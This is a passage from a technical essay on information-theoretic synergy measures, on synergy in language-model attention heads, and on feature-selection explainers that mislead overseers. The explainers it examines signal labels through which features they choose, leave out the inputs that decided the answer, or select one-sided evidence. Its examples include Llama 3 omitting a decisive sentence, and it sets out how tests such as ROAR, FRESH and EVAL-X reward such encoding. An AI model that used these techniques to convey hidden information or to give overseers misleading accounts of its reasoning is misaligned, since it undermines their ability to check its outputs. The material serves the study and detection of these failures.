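These measures are hard to compute, and with three features some attractive axioms also contradict each other. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that no extension of the 2013 measure to Williams and Beer's full set of parts keeps every part nonnegative. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives the standard counterexample, in which two features are independent fair bits, the third is their XOR, and the answer consists of all three.

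Any two of these features determine the third and the answer, so the total information is 2 bits. Feature 1 carries 1 bit about the answer. Features 2 and 3 together also carry that bit, but by the identity property neither carries any of it alone, because any two of the three features are independent. The identity property applies here because the answer can be relabelled as a copy of whichever two features are being compared. So the part "feature 1, or features 2 and 3 together" contains 1 bit. By the same reasoning, the corresponding parts for feature 2 and feature 3 contain 1 bit each. These three parts add up to 3 bits, which exceeds the total of 2, so some other part must be negative.

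*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) proves that, for three or more features, requiring every part of the decomposition to be nonnegative is incompatible with a chain rule for the features, which governs how the decomposition changes once some features are known. The two requirements are compatible for two features.

Liardi and colleagues counted at least 19 proposed measures and found no consensus. They checked each against twenty properties and used an automatic theorem prover to find which properties can hold together. Under Williams and Beer's axioms, a measure for two features has to give up only the chain rule for answers. With three or more features, a measure can keep 18 of the properties if it allows negative parts. If the parts must be nonnegative, it has to give up more, including either invariance to relabelling or the identity property. The measure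 of Bertschinger and colleagues satisfies 16 properties, more than any other, but gives a full decomposition only for two features. No existing measure satisfies the theoretical maximum number of properties, which suggests to Liardi and colleagues that there are more contradictions to find.

They advise choosing a measure by its use. The parts must be nonnegative if they are to be read as amounts of information that a person could transmit or exploit. Measures that allow negative parts are also an option for someone willing to read a negative part as misinformation, meaning an observation that leaves the observer further from the truth. This advice is sensible, but it means that a system's synergy has no single value until someone specifies the measure.

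Merging features into two groups avoids the worst problems. Bertschinger and colleagues suggest computing the unique information of one feature relative to all the others together, and Van Santen and colleagues' ranges hold for any two merged groups. But merging hides the synergy among features within a group.

### Cheaper summaries

O-information gives one number for a whole set of variables. It treats the answer as one more variable, so three features and an answer make n = 4:

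Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(all except Xᵢ)]

O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. Three fair bits and their parity together have 3 bits of entropy, any three of these four variables also have 3 bits, and each has 1 bit alone. So Ω = 2 × 3 + 4 × (1 − 3) = −2. If the three bits are instead copies of the answer, Ω = +2. O-information therefore separates two cases that interaction information does not distinguish.

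O-information measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy. It is 0 for the letter and digit. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) notes that a fall in an already negative value can reflect more synergy, less redundancy or some of both, and therefore also reports S-information. O-information also does not distinguish the answer from the other variables. If three features are two fair bits and their XOR, and the answer is an unrelated coin flip, O-information is −1 even though the features carry no information about the answer.

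Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, wanted a score that focuses on the answer and that they could compute for many features. For each of N features, they subtract what the feature carries alone and what all the others carry together from the joint information, then average the results:

synergy score = I(all; Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(all except Xᵢ; Y) + I(Xᵢ; Y)]

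This takes only 2N + 1 mutual information terms, or 21 for ten features. With two features, "all the others" means the other feature, so the score reduces to ordinary interaction information and is also 0 for the letter and digit.

Shamir's scheme shows a less obvious weakness. With a secret from 0 to 6, as in the earlier example, the three pieces together carry log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. One piece carries nothing, but any two carry all 2.81 bits, so subtracting what the other two carry from the total leaves 0 and the spare piece hides the synergy. The table compares the summaries for three features, in bits. A positive number indicates synergy in every column except O-information, where a negative number does.

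| Case | Joint minus sum of singles | Interaction information | O-information | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the answer | −2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Parity of three bits | +1 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Secret recoverable from any two pieces | +2.81 | −5.61 | 0 | 0 |

When features are individually uninformative, the simplest measure, joint information minus the sum of the information each feature carries alone, is a better first check for an overseer than the more elaborate scores. As described earlier, overlap between informative features can cancel synergy in this measure, but features that carry no information alone have no such overlap. Neither this measure nor O-information shows which features work together.

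All these summaries require estimating the information in the whole group, which takes far more data than estimating it for single features. *Statistical Dark Matter* notes that many current methods look only at groups of three or four variables. It analyses statistical and machine-learning models using synthetic and random data, and finds that synergy becomes much more prominent in larger groups.

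### Measurements inside language models

The largest claim about synergy in language models comes from Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They studied attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. They recorded the size (L2 norm) of each head's output at every token while a model generated 100-token responses to prompts from six categories of cognitive task. For every pair of heads, they then used integrated information decomposition, which extends partial information decomposition to time series, to analyze how the two heads' present activity predicts their later activity. They ranked each head by whether its interactions were more synergistic or more redundant.

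Middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic, and early and late layers as mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units were experts (subnetworks, only a few of which are active at a time). In public training snapshots of Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random or redundant heads. They then trained half of the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, with five runs per condition. Training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half, by about 1.4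 standard deviations, or the redundant half, by about 5.0. When they trained the model on worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

These experiments are good evidence that the ranking finds heads that matter, but weaker evidence that those heads matter because of synergy. Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so comparing them with heads from anywhere in the model doesn't separate the effects of synergy and position.

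The choice of measure adds to the doubt. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study used minimum mutual information, which sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts of information that the two features provide separately. This is the upper end of the range that Van Santen and colleagues describe, so it makes synergy as large as possible. In an ordinary two-feature decomposition, it gives the two-bit copy 1 bit of synergy. The future of two heads is a composite answer of the same kind, so two heads that each predict only their own future could appear synergistic without combining any information. Riedl and Rosas also note that the study measured only pairs, so it would miss a parity of three heads.

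*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scored what groups of three attention heads add beyond their pairs in early layers of GPT-2, BERT and a third model. Every group was redundant, which fits the other study's finding that early layers are redundant. Under the paper's approximation, a pair's score is the mutual information between its two heads, which can't be negative, so the positive scores for all pairs are not evidence of synergy.

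Westphal and colleagues used their averaged score in a training objective that rewards informative predictions and penalises complexity. They found a compression phase, in which the complexity term fell, both in image networks and when fine-tuning the language model BERT. They estimated information by sorting network outputs into bins. This method is fast enough to repeat throughout training but can be very inaccurate, so they rely on the trend rather than the values.

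Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, decompose the steps of a model's written reasoning. The two features are the current step and all earlier steps, and the answer is the model's final answer. They turn each into a numerical embedding, sort the embeddings into discrete categories and apply the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues. They count a step as repetitive if its redundancy with earlier steps exceeds both its unique information and its synergy, with an adjustable weight on these two.

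On annotated examples of redundant steps, this was over 10 percentage points more accurate than methods based on similarity or on information gain. Across solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, the repetitiveness of a solution correlated with its length, at 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Some of this correlation is expected, because the index for a whole solution counts repetitive steps, and a longer solution has more steps to count. Halder and colleagues found better support by fine-tuning a smaller model on solutions with different levels of repetitiveness. Less repetitive training data produced more efficient reasoning (a correlation of −0.97, with another language model as the judge), while task performance largely held up. This supports the redundancy measurement but hardly tests the synergy part.

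Synergy figures from such studies aren't comparable because the studies use different measures. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which decomposes the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, uses minimum mutual information. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues, as Halder and colleagues do. For the two-bit copy, minimum mutual information gives 1 bit of synergy and the Bertschinger measure gives 0.

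The experiment that Riedl and Rosas describe, in which ten agents guessed numbers, handled this problem better by repeating the analysis with two redundancy measures. It also randomly assigned groups to receive no special instructions, personas, or personas and a prompt to think about what the other agents might do. The last condition made the groups' behaviour much more stable. Synergy and redundancy together predicted whether a group succeeded, but neither did alone. The agents needed to aim at the same total while making different guesses.

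## Explanations that carry the answer in the choice of features

Sea and sky, the two features in the boat and island pictures, have no synergy. Both occur in every picture, so an overseer who sees them together still has a 50% chance of naming the right class. The explainer reveals the class through its choice of feature. It identifies the class from the whole picture, then shows sea for a boat and sky for an island.

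### How the choice becomes a code

The explainer changes the statistics of sea without changing a single picture:

| | Boats | Islands | Precision of sea as evidence for "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that contain sea | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Pictures for which the explainer shows sea | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |

A predictor trained on the explainer's selections gets only the second row, where sea is perfect evidence. If the explainer mistakes five boats for islands and five islands for boats, the second row becomes 95 and 5, and the predictor is right 95% of the time. The predictor's accuracy therefore measures how well the explainer classifies pictures. That accuracy would be the same if the explainer showed a blank left corner for boats and a blank right corner for islands.

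A select-then-predict system can learn such a code without anyone designing it, because its generator and predictor share one loss, which falls whenever the prediction improves, whatever the reason. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls this degeneration. In its simplest example, the generator keeps only the first word of a text if the label is 0 and only the last word if the label is 1. The word's position reveals the label and one word is a very short selection, so the networks can reach a very low loss even when the selected words are uninformative. Such a code can develop gradually during training. If the generator happens to keep commas slightly more often in negative reviews, the predictor can learn to use this difference, and training on the shared loss then reinforces it in the generator.

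The penalty on length favors codes, since real evidence may take a phrase while a code takes one word. Even one feature can be enough for a code. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the choice of a single pixel can convey up to 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to name one of ten digits. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed that joint training permits this kind of encoding, and their one-pixel experiment with L2X is an example. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) points out that the chosen pixel was black and in the background.

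Codes in text are harder to recognise because words usually carry some information of their own. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* trained the system of Lei and colleagues on sentences about the appearance of beer, with strict limits on how much text the generator could keep. The generator tended to keep colours. For example, it kept only "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so a generator can reserve some colours for good ratings and others for bad ones. Accuracy on new reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. This gap is consistent with a code that overfitted the training data. But colour may also be real evidence of how good a beer looks, so the experiment only suggests that the generator used a code.

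Another experiment in the same paper is more convincing. The generator received an extra input, the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full review. With 10% of the words kept, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, almost the 87.6% that the full text allowed. Meanwhile the share of kept words that matched the human annotations fell from 86% to 68%. The predictions improved as the evidence got worse. (The paper's remedy is a third network that tries to predict the label from the discarded words.)

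### A predictor that never learns the code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proposed separating the two networks. Their test, EVAL-X, trains a new predictor on randomly chosen subsets of features. The choice of features is unrelated to the label, so this predictor can learn only from their values. It then receives the explainer's selections, and the score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label. In the boat example, the predictor would give each class a probability of 0.5, so the explainer would score ln 0.5 = −0.69, the same as for guessing. With a predictor that had learned the code, the explainer would score 0, the highest possible score.

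REAL-X uses the same idea to train an explainer. The predictor first learns from random subsets of features, and the explainer then learns to pick ones that help this predictor.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) compares REAL-X with jointly trained methods on a standard synthetic benchmark. Each input has eleven features, all random numbers. In the harder versions, the sign of the eleventh determines which of two formulas produces the label, and the formulas use different features. An explainer has to look at the eleventh feature to know which others matter, so its explanation should include it. In one version, INVASE, a jointly trained method, showed 91% of the relevant features but included the eleventh for only 56% of inputs. In another version, it included the eleventh for 41%. REAL-X included it every time in both versions,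 but in the first, 42% of the features it showed were irrelevant, compared with 10% for INVASE.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues give a general definition that doesn't depend on how anyone trained the explainer. They treat an explanation as two pieces of information, the set v of features that the explainer shows and the values a of those features. Let Eᵥ be 1 if the explainer shows exactly the set v and 0 if it shows anything else. An explainer is encoding if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability,

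the label and Eᵥ are dependent, given that the features in v have the values a.

To check this, one would collect every input in which these features have these values, whether or not the explainer shows them, and compare the labels of the inputs for which it does show them with the labels of the rest. All 200 pictures contain sea, but the 100 for which the explainer shows sea are all labelled boat and the other 100 are all labelled island, so the explainer is encoding.

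An explainer can't be encoding if it always shows the same features, because Eᵥ never varies, or if it chooses them by coin toss, because the toss is unrelated to the label. The definition applies only if the shown values don't determine the choice of features and the choice gives information about the label that the values don't.

A less obvious case has three independent fair bits, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The explainer may show one bit, and it shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Suppose it shows a = 1:

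- Among all inputs with a = 1, the label is 1 in 70% of cases. Half of these inputs have c = 1, where the figure is 90%, and the other half have c = 0, where a is irrelevant and the figure is 50%.
- Among the inputs with a = 1 for which the explainer shows a, the label is 1 in 90% of cases.
- Among the inputs with a = 1 for which it shows b instead, the label is 1 in 50% of cases.

The last two figures differ, so the explainer is encoding. The value of a alone carries 0.12 bits about the label, but an overseer who knows the explainer's habit gets 0.53 bits. Unlike sea, the bit shown is relevant, but the overseer can't see why because c never appears. If the explainer instead showed c together with a or b, the shown values would fully determine the choice of features, leaving nothing to encode. Puli and colleagues call such explanations "what you see is what you get".

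They call a feature like c a control flow input, and give a medical example from Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, cardiac imaging is informative about the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. If an explainer shows a doctor the relevant image but leaves out the troponin value, the doctor can't tell why that image is relevant.

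The definition also covers an explainer that swaps in a more persuasive feature. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", the words "not great" describe the film, but "terrible" on its own is a stronger sign of a bad review. An explainer can conclude from "not great" that the review is negative and then show "terrible" instead.

### Tests that reward codes

Puli and colleagues call a test a weak detector if it never gives its best possible score to an encoding explainer, and a strong detector if it ranks every non-encoding explainer above every encoding one.

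In the paper's analysis, ROAR and FRESH test an explanation by removing the features it shows, which ROAR masks and FRESH deletes. If a new predictor can't do better than guessing from what remains, the explanation is taken to contain everything useful and gets the top score. In the three-bit example, the explainer shows a when c is 1, leaving b and c. Then b is irrelevant, and c alone carries no information about the label. The same holds when c is 0, with a and b exchanged. The encoding explainer therefore gets a perfect score even though c was essential and never shown, so neither test is even a weak detector. Both fail because of synergy, since removing one member of an informative combination can make the other look useless.

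EVAL-X is a weak detector. Its best possible score requires that the shown values predict the label as well as the full input does, which leaves nothing for the choice to add. But people usually want short explanations, and a short explanation may be unable to reach that score. Among explainers that show one bit, the encoding one does best:

| What the explainer shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
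|---|---|---|---|
| c, together with a or b as c dictates | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| a if c is 1, b if c is 0 | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The EVAL-X predictor doesn't use the code. When a = 1, it correctly gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7. But the explainer shows a only in cases where a is right 90% of the time, so the predictor is right more often than its probabilities imply. Using c to choose what to show therefore improves the explainer's score, even though the predictor doesn't treat that choice as a message.

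Scoring with log-probabilities matters here. If EVAL-X counted correct answers instead, the encoding explainer would get 90%, which is also the best anyone can do with all three bits. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explainers likewise matched the best possible explainer when the score was accuracy or a ranking measure.

STRIPE-X, their own test, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

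STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average information between the label and Eᵥ, given the shown values)

In the three-bit example, this information is 0.102 nats, or 0.147 bits. It equals the interaction information of a and c about the label, so the penalty here measures the synergy between the displayed bit and the bit that determined the choice. The table uses α = 20, as Puli and colleagues did throughout.

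They prove that for any encoding explainer and any non-encoding one, a large enough α ranks the non-encoding one higher, though how large depends on the pair. At α = 20, an encoding explainer with an EVAL-X score of −0.44 would still beat "always c" if its choice of features conveyed less than about 0.018 bits. Raising α catches weaker codes but also magnifies errors in the estimated information, which comes from trained models.

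The standard itself is also open to question, because a strong detector has to rank "always c", which gives an overseer no information, above an explainer that finds the relevant bit every time. STRIPE-X seems more useful for flagging encoding than for ranking explainers. With exact probabilities, every non-encoding explainer scores at least minus the entropy of the label (−0.69 for two equally likely classes), so a score below that proves encoding, though a higher score doesn't rule it out.

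Puli and colleagues also tried the tests on images made of four patches, two of them coloured and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour determined which animal set the label. The results followed the same pattern as those in the table. On EVAL-X, an encoding explainer that showed only the decisive animal scored −0.41, ahead of −0.61 for one that always showed the same patch. On STRIPE-X, the encoding explainer scored −0.87 and fell behind the other, which scored −0.61. On ROAR, the encoding explainer scored the same as the best possible explanation.

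They then trained REAL-X to show a single patch. Its choices matched those of the encoding explainer on every image, even though REAL-X is designed to prevent encoding. No one-patch explanation could have included both the colour and the animal, so the limit on length created the problem. Such limits are common because short explanations are easier for people to use.

All of these scores are reliable only if the models used to compute them are accurate. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which the label is the XOR of two bits, and the EVAL-X predictor wrongly predicts one class with certainty whenever its input includes a particular noise feature, and the other class whenever it includes another. An explainer can then get a perfect score by revealing the noise feature that matches the label. Some errors of this kind are likely because the predictor must handle an enormous number of possible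 subsets, and training an explainer against the predictor rewards finding them.

### Film reviews and a missing sentence

Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X on explanations from Llama 3, a language model. They generated 10,000 short reviews that gave one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film. The second sentence was either a closing remark or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The model had to judge the sentiment about the film and list the words it had used to do so.

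Given a review that called a day "resplendent" and a film "hollow", Llama 3 listed only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it listed only "resplendent". In more than 70% of the data, it picked the adjective that really described the film and left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 limit. This has the same structure as the three-bit example, with the second sentence in the role of c.

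Someone who reads only "resplendent" would get the right sentiment but conclude that only the adjective mattered. The researchers note that a smaller model trained on such explanations could learn to ignore the second sentence.

The prompt told the model to include all the words it had looked at, and Puli and colleagues stress that the model encoded despite this instruction. But the prompt also asked for as few words as possible, which conflicts with that instruction. The result shows that encoding can arise in ordinary use without joint training. It is weak evidence about how often this happens, because it comes from one model, now well behind the best, and from reviews the researchers built around a control flow sentence.

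### What the explainer may look at

Oosterhuis and colleagues independently reached a similar definition and called the problem leakage. An explainer has label leakage if, given the shown values, knowing that it selected those features changes the probability of the label. This is essentially what Puli and colleagues call encoding. An explainer has feature leakage if its selection reveals something about the values of the features it doesn't show.

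In their smallest example, the label is the sum of two independent fair bits:

| First bit | Second bit | What the explainer shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First bit: 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second bit: 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second bit: 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The four displays all differ, so an overseer who knows the scheme can recover both bits and the label, even though the explainer shows only three of the eight bits in the table. Without leakage, an overseer would need to see both bits to be certain of the sum.

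Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that an explainer has neither kind of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features in that selection. This is stricter than the definition of Puli and colleagues, which lets an explainer base its selection on an irrelevant hidden feature, since this reveals something about that feature to the overseer but nothing about the label.

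Their method SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion) satisfies the condition by construction. It picks the first feature without seeing any of the input, uses that feature's value to decide whether to stop or which feature to show next, and never hides a feature it has shown. On the three-bit example it could show c first and then a or b. However, the first choice follows the same rule for every input. If an explainer may show only one feature, and all combinations of values are possible, its choice can't depend on the input. Always showing a and always showing b are then the best one-bit explanations without leakage.

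Leakage can therefore be detected from outside, because an explainer that performs better than the condition allows must be leaking. Oosterhuis and colleagues used ten fair bits and a label that depended on all of them, and computed the lowest error possible without leakage for each average number of shown bits. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all had errors below this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two bits. Every method had access to all 1,024 possible inputs, so sampling error can't explain the results.

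*Hide&Seek* (2026) nevertheless says that REAL-X avoids information leakage. The disagreement seems to come from two ideas of what counts as a leak. The REAL-X predictor was trained on random subsets of features, so it can't decode the explainer's choice as a message. But the explainer still uses features that it doesn't show when it makes that choice, which can raise its score even without a message, as the three-bit example shows.

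*Hide&Seek* trains both networks together and replaces the features that the explainer leaves out with random draws from their usual distribution. Other methods insert a fixed blank value, which lets the predictor see which features are missing. With random replacements, a predictor in the boat example would receive some sea and some sky every time and couldn't easily tell which one the explainer had picked. This should make it much harder for the explainer to signal the answer through choices like sea or sky. Random replacement doesn't restrict what information the explainer can use to make its choice, so by itself it doesn't meet the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues.

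### Leaving out the evidence against

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, use "label leakage" in a different sense. Popular methods such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM are class-dependent, meaning they score how much each feature supports a particular class. If that class is the true label, the explainer has access to the answer and can leave out features that count against it. Under the paper's test, leakage occurs if the true label's average log-probability is higher given only the shown features than given all of them.

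Suppose ten independent signals are each right 60% of the time, and six point to class A and four to class B. Together, the ten give odds of 2.25 to 1 for A, or 69%. An explanation for A that shows only the six supporting signals gives odds of 11.4 to 1, or 92%. An explanation for B that shows only the other four gives 84% for B. The signals shown are real in both cases, but an overseer who treats them as all the evidence would be far too confident in the class the explanation supports.

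In the paper's medical example, a discharge note says the patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission. Without the word "denies", the chance might appear to be 80%.

An overseer needs no knowledge of the explainer's habits to be misled in this way. With the sea and the sky, the shown values say too little and the choice supplies the rest. With one-sided evidence, the values themselves say too much. The definitions therefore classify cases differently:

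| Case | Label leakage (Jethani) | Label leakage (Oosterhuis) | Feature leakage (Oosterhuis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea for boats, sky for islands | No | Yes | Yes |
| a or b, as the hidden bit c dictates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the signals that support the true label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choice based on an irrelevant hidden feature | No | No | Yes |

EVAL-X offers no protection in the third case. Its predictor also takes the shown values at face value, so one-sided selection raises the score.

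Jethani and colleagues prove that, under their definition of leakage, an explainer can't leak the true label on average if it doesn't receive that label. An explainer that uses the model's predicted class can still make that class look too likely for particular inputs. The researchers recommend "distribution-aware" explainers, which keep the probabilities of all classes close to those implied by the full input.

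In experiments with heart recordings, retinal images and discharge notes, many class-dependent methods that received the true label did better with a few features than the predictor did with all of them. The distribution-aware methods exceeded the predictor in only two cases, and only slightly. Those two results must be estimation error, since the paper's proof rules out real leakage. When the class-dependent methods used the predicted class instead, the advantage was less clear. A distribution-aware method was clearly best on the retinal images, but on the other two datasets the best methods of both kinds were within each other's margins of error.

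One objection is that a user may want to know what supports one class. Jethani and colleagues accept this and give the example of a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop bacteria from growing. The chemist asks about the same outcome for every molecule, so the choice of class reveals nothing about the answer, and the search for a better molecule requires one-sided evidence. How best to test such an explanation is still an open question.

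For an overseer who has to decide whether a prediction is right, however, the class being explained changes from case to case and comes from the system under review, so the overseer would have to see the explanation for every class. This is manageable with two classes, where six signals for A and four for B bring the odds back to 2.25 to 1. Jethani and colleagues think that with many classes, people may not realistically be able to combine all the explanations.

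## Features that are uninformative singly but informative as a set

The code built from sea and sky is easy to exploit because every picture contains both. Anyone can show the overseer the sky in a picture of a boat, and the overseer will answer "island". One defence is to train the overseer against a second explainer that tries to mislead it, as Wäldchen and colleagues do in the Merlin-Arthur classifier. Merlin picks features that should lead to the right class, and Morgana picks features that should lead to a wrong one. Arthur, the verifier, names a class or answers "don't know" without knowing which of them sent the feature. In some datasets, Merlin can still use uninformative features despite this defence.

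### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset of 14 pictures from six different fish and six different fruits:

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with one item | Six, each with a different fish | Six, each with a different fruit |
| Pictures with six items | One, with all the fruit | One, with all the fish |

A feature here is a single fish or fruit, and Merlin may show one of them. Suppose one of the fish is a trout. It appears in one picture from each class, alone in the first and with the other fish in the second. Its precision is therefore 0.5, and it gives 0 bits of information about the class. The same is true of the other eleven items.

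Suppose Arthur answers "first class" to any fish and "second class" to any fruit. For the twelve pictures with one item, Merlin shows that item and Arthur is right. The picture with all the fruit belongs to the first class, but Merlin has no fish to show, so Arthur gets it wrong. Arthur also gets the picture with all the fish wrong, because it belongs to the second class and has no fruit. Completeness, the rate at which Merlin's features lead Arthur to the right class, is 6/7 in each class.

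To fool Arthur, Morgana needs a fruit in a picture of the first class or a fish in a picture of the second. Twelve of the pictures contain no such item, so Morgana can succeed only on the two crowded ones, where Arthur was already wrong. Soundness, the rate at which Arthur avoids giving Morgana a wrong answer, is therefore also 6/7. Morgana would succeed every time against the sea-and-sky code.

The presence of any fish can indicate the class even when the presence of a particular kind of fish does not. Seven pictures contain at least one fish, and six of them belong to the first class, so "there is a fish" gives odds of 6 to 1 for that class. "There is a trout" gives even odds, because it is true of one of those six pictures and of the crowded picture, which is not in the first class. The same holds for each of the other five fish. The crowded picture is counted once among the pictures with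 any fish, but it is counted again for each kind of fish, each time against a single first-class picture.

*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) gives a version with four letters and four digits, where completeness and soundness are both 4/5. It describes the problem as a gap between two precisions. The first is the precision of the whole set of features that Arthur accepts for a class, which completeness and soundness reveal. The second is the average precision of the features Merlin shows, which an overseer cares about but usually can't observe. In the fish example, the first is 6/7 and the second is 1/2.

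The gap grows with the number of items. With n fish and n fruits there are 2(n + 1) pictures, and Arthur still fails on only two of them:

| Fish (and fruits) | Pictures | Precision of each item | Arthur's error rate with Merlin | Arthur's error rate with Morgana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 0.5 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 99 | 200 | 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 999 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Both error rates are 1/(n + 1), so they can be arbitrarily small while each feature alone remains uninformative. With 99 fish, someone who mistook Arthur's 99% accuracy for the precision of the features would estimate that the features carry at least 0.92 bits on average, when they actually carry 0.

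### Defining the asymmetry

The trick works because the fish are spread out in one class and packed together in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation (AFC) and measure it with a number κ. Take a class, a set of features F and one feature z from that set. Then

κ(z, F) = P(z | other class, F) / P(z | this class, F)

Here P(z | this class, F) is the proportion of inputs that contain z, among the inputs of this class that contain at least one feature from F. If the features in F always occur together, this proportion is 1 for each of them. If no two ever occur in the same input, the proportions average 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of features in F. A large ratio therefore means that the features occur together in the other class and apart in this one.

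For the trout, with F as the set of all fish and the first class as "this class":

- One picture in the second class contains fish, and it contains the trout, so the numerator is 1.
- Six pictures in the first class contain fish, and one of them contains the trout, so the denominator is 1/6.
- The ratio is 6.

The ratio also equals the odds of this class given "some feature from F" divided by its odds given z. For the trout, this is 6/1 divided by 1/1, or 6. So κ(z, F) is the factor by which a feature can be weaker evidence than the set it comes from.

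The AFC of a dataset combines these ratios:

κ = max over classes and sets F of { average over inputs y of [ max of κ(z, F) over the features z of F in y ] }

The average is over the inputs y of the chosen class that contain at least one feature from F. Averaging over inputs instead of features keeps a large number of very rare features from dominating the result. The inner maximum takes the worst feature Merlin could show from each input. The outer maximum is there because Merlin and Arthur may agree on any set of features and use it for either class.

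In the fish-and-fruit data, every item occurs once in each class. The ratio for every item in F is then the number of pictures in this class with something from F, divided by the number in the other class. This makes it easy to check which set is the worst, again taking the first class as "this class":

| Set F | Pictures in the first class | Pictures in the second class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
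| The trout alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three fish | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All six fish | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| All six fish and one fruit | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| All twelve items | 7 | 7 | 1 |

No other set does better than the six fish, and the fruits give the same value for the second class, so κ = 6. With n fish and n fruits, κ = n.

The result depends on what counts as a feature. If Merlin could only report "a fish" or "a fruit" without showing which one, there would be two features instead of twelve. "A fish" would have a precision of 6/7 as evidence for the first class, and κ would fall to 1. An overseer who sees a picture of a trout and notices only that it is a fish is therefore better informed than one who looks up how often trout occur in each class. But an explainer that highlights part of an image shows a particular trout, and Wäldchen and colleagues want to guarantee the precision of that feature.

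A large κ also doesn't mean that Merlin's features are poor. Suppose 100 phishing emails each use a different stock phrase, and one of 100 harmless emails is a warning from the IT department that quotes all 100 phrases. Each phrase has a precision of 0.5, and κ is 100. If there were instead 1,000 phishing emails, with each phrase in ten of them, and the harmless emails stayed the same, κ would still be 100, but each phrase would have a precision of 10/11. κ limits how far the quality of single features can fall below that of the set, which is why it appears in the guarantees for the Merlin-Arthur classifier.

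### An upper limit

The fish trick needs a picture with room for all the fish. Wäldchen and colleagues turn this into a general bound: κ is never larger than K, the largest number of features that any one input contains. The proof is short:

1. Fix a class and a set F. From each input of this class that contains something from F, pick the feature with the highest ratio. Let w(z) be the share of these inputs for which the pick is z.
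2. An input can only supply a feature it contains, so P(z | this class, F) is at least w(z).
3. The average in the definition of κ is the sum of w(z) × P(z | other class, F) / P(z | this class, F) over all z. By step 2, this is at most the sum of P(z | other class, F).
4. That sum is the average number of features from F in those inputs of the other class that contain any. An average can't exceed the maximum, so it is at most K.

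For the fish, the sum in step 3 has six terms of 1, so the bound is exact. Step 4 also shows that K is often too high, because the ratio depends on the average. If the second class had six more pictures with one fish each, seven of its pictures would contain fish, with an average of 12/7 fish per picture. The ratio for the set of all fish would fall from 6 to about 1.7, even though one picture would still contain six.

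Whether the bound is useful depends on which features Merlin may show. In a 28 × 28 pixel image, a 5 × 5 patch fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so κ is at most 576. For patches of a fixed size and shape, K grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. For text, *Interactive Classification 3*, a blog post about the Merlin-Arthur work, counts runs of consecutive words. A 20-word sentence has 210 of them, and their number grows with the square of the sentence's length.

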